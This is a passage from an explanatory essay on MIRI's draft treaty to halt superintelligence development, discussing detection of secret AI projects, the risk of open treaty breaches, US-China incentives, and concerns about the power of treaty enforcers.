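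The chance of detecting a secret AI project in time depends on how long the project takes. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 10% chance of discovering a hidden data centre each month, independent of other months. If the project needs 12 months, they have a 72% chance of finding the data centre before the project finishes. If better algorithms cut that to 4 months, the chance falls to 34%. Regular inspections can miss a secret project altogether, as they did in Iraq. In the 1980s, international inspectors visited the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared and reported nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings, some at the same site. The weapons work became known after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

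A hidden AI project would be difficult to run because it would need thousands of unrecorded chips, a large and steady supply of electricity, and skilled researchers whose absence from their usual jobs nobody noticed. A country would be more likely to manage this if it began before the treaty. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably didn't exist in 2025 but might appear once governments understood the military value of superintelligence, which is one of their reasons for not delaying an agreement.

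A country could also break the treaty openly. Because the draft leaves existing data centres standing, a government could expel the inspectors and start training immediately. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in a little over three weeks. Sanctions would hardly have begun to work by then. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say destroying the chips and the factories might extend the warning time to a decade or more. They decided against it because people would also lose the AI they already use. This is a surprisingly large concession for a treaty meant to prevent extinction, but a stricter draft would be even less likely to find signatories.

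### Whether the United States would give up its lead

Bessent describes the lead of American laboratories as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, some of which he says attackers already use. An official who believes that will think a halt would help China. If superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, a treaty to halt development would require the country most likely to gain that dominance to stop pursuing it.

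A halt would preserve much of the current American advantage, at least for a while. Each country could keep using the models it already had, and the American ones are better. The United States also has several times as many AI chips as China to run them on. It would, however, give up the chance to extend its lead to superintelligence, and it would lose ground if China cheated and it didn't. The Chinese government might have the stronger objection, since the treaty would keep it in second place. It would probably ask for something in return, such as an end to export controls. The United States would then have to decide whether to allow chip sales to a rival that might later expel the inspectors.

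The appeal of a treaty depends on what would happen without one. For the United States, a treaty is a bad deal compared with a safe American victory. It looks much better to someone who expects that the American lead will last only months, that neither country can control superintelligence, or that a losing rival might attack. American and Chinese officials could therefore disagree about a treaty because they expect different outcomes without one, which is also why people disagree about the race. Better inspections wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

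### Who would control the enforcers

A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence would give the officials enforcing it a great deal of power. Under MIRI's draft, they would know where nearly all the world's AI chips were, decide which research was legal, keep track of thousands of researchers, and authorise action against countries that disobeyed. A government could use the same powers to silence a critic who was a computer scientist, or to shut down a company that supported the opposition.

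Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that does what it is told, they think perhaps one to ten people might control it, with hardly any public oversight. Governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some nuclear research secret, and this has not made them dictatorships. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries.

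This answer is reasonable for the United States and China, because each would watch for abuses that might give the other an advantage, but it offers less to everyone else. The two members of the Executive Council could agree on rules that suited them both and impose them on countries that had no vote, much as the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their own weapons for more than fifty years while forbidding them to others. Neither would have much reason to object if the other used the treaty against its own citizens, since that wouldn't threaten the agreement.

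The problem would return when the halt ended. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be a single AI project under worldwide monitoring, which would avoid a race. Whoever directed that project would have the only legal route to superintelligence, and the draft leaves the choice of director to future leaders.
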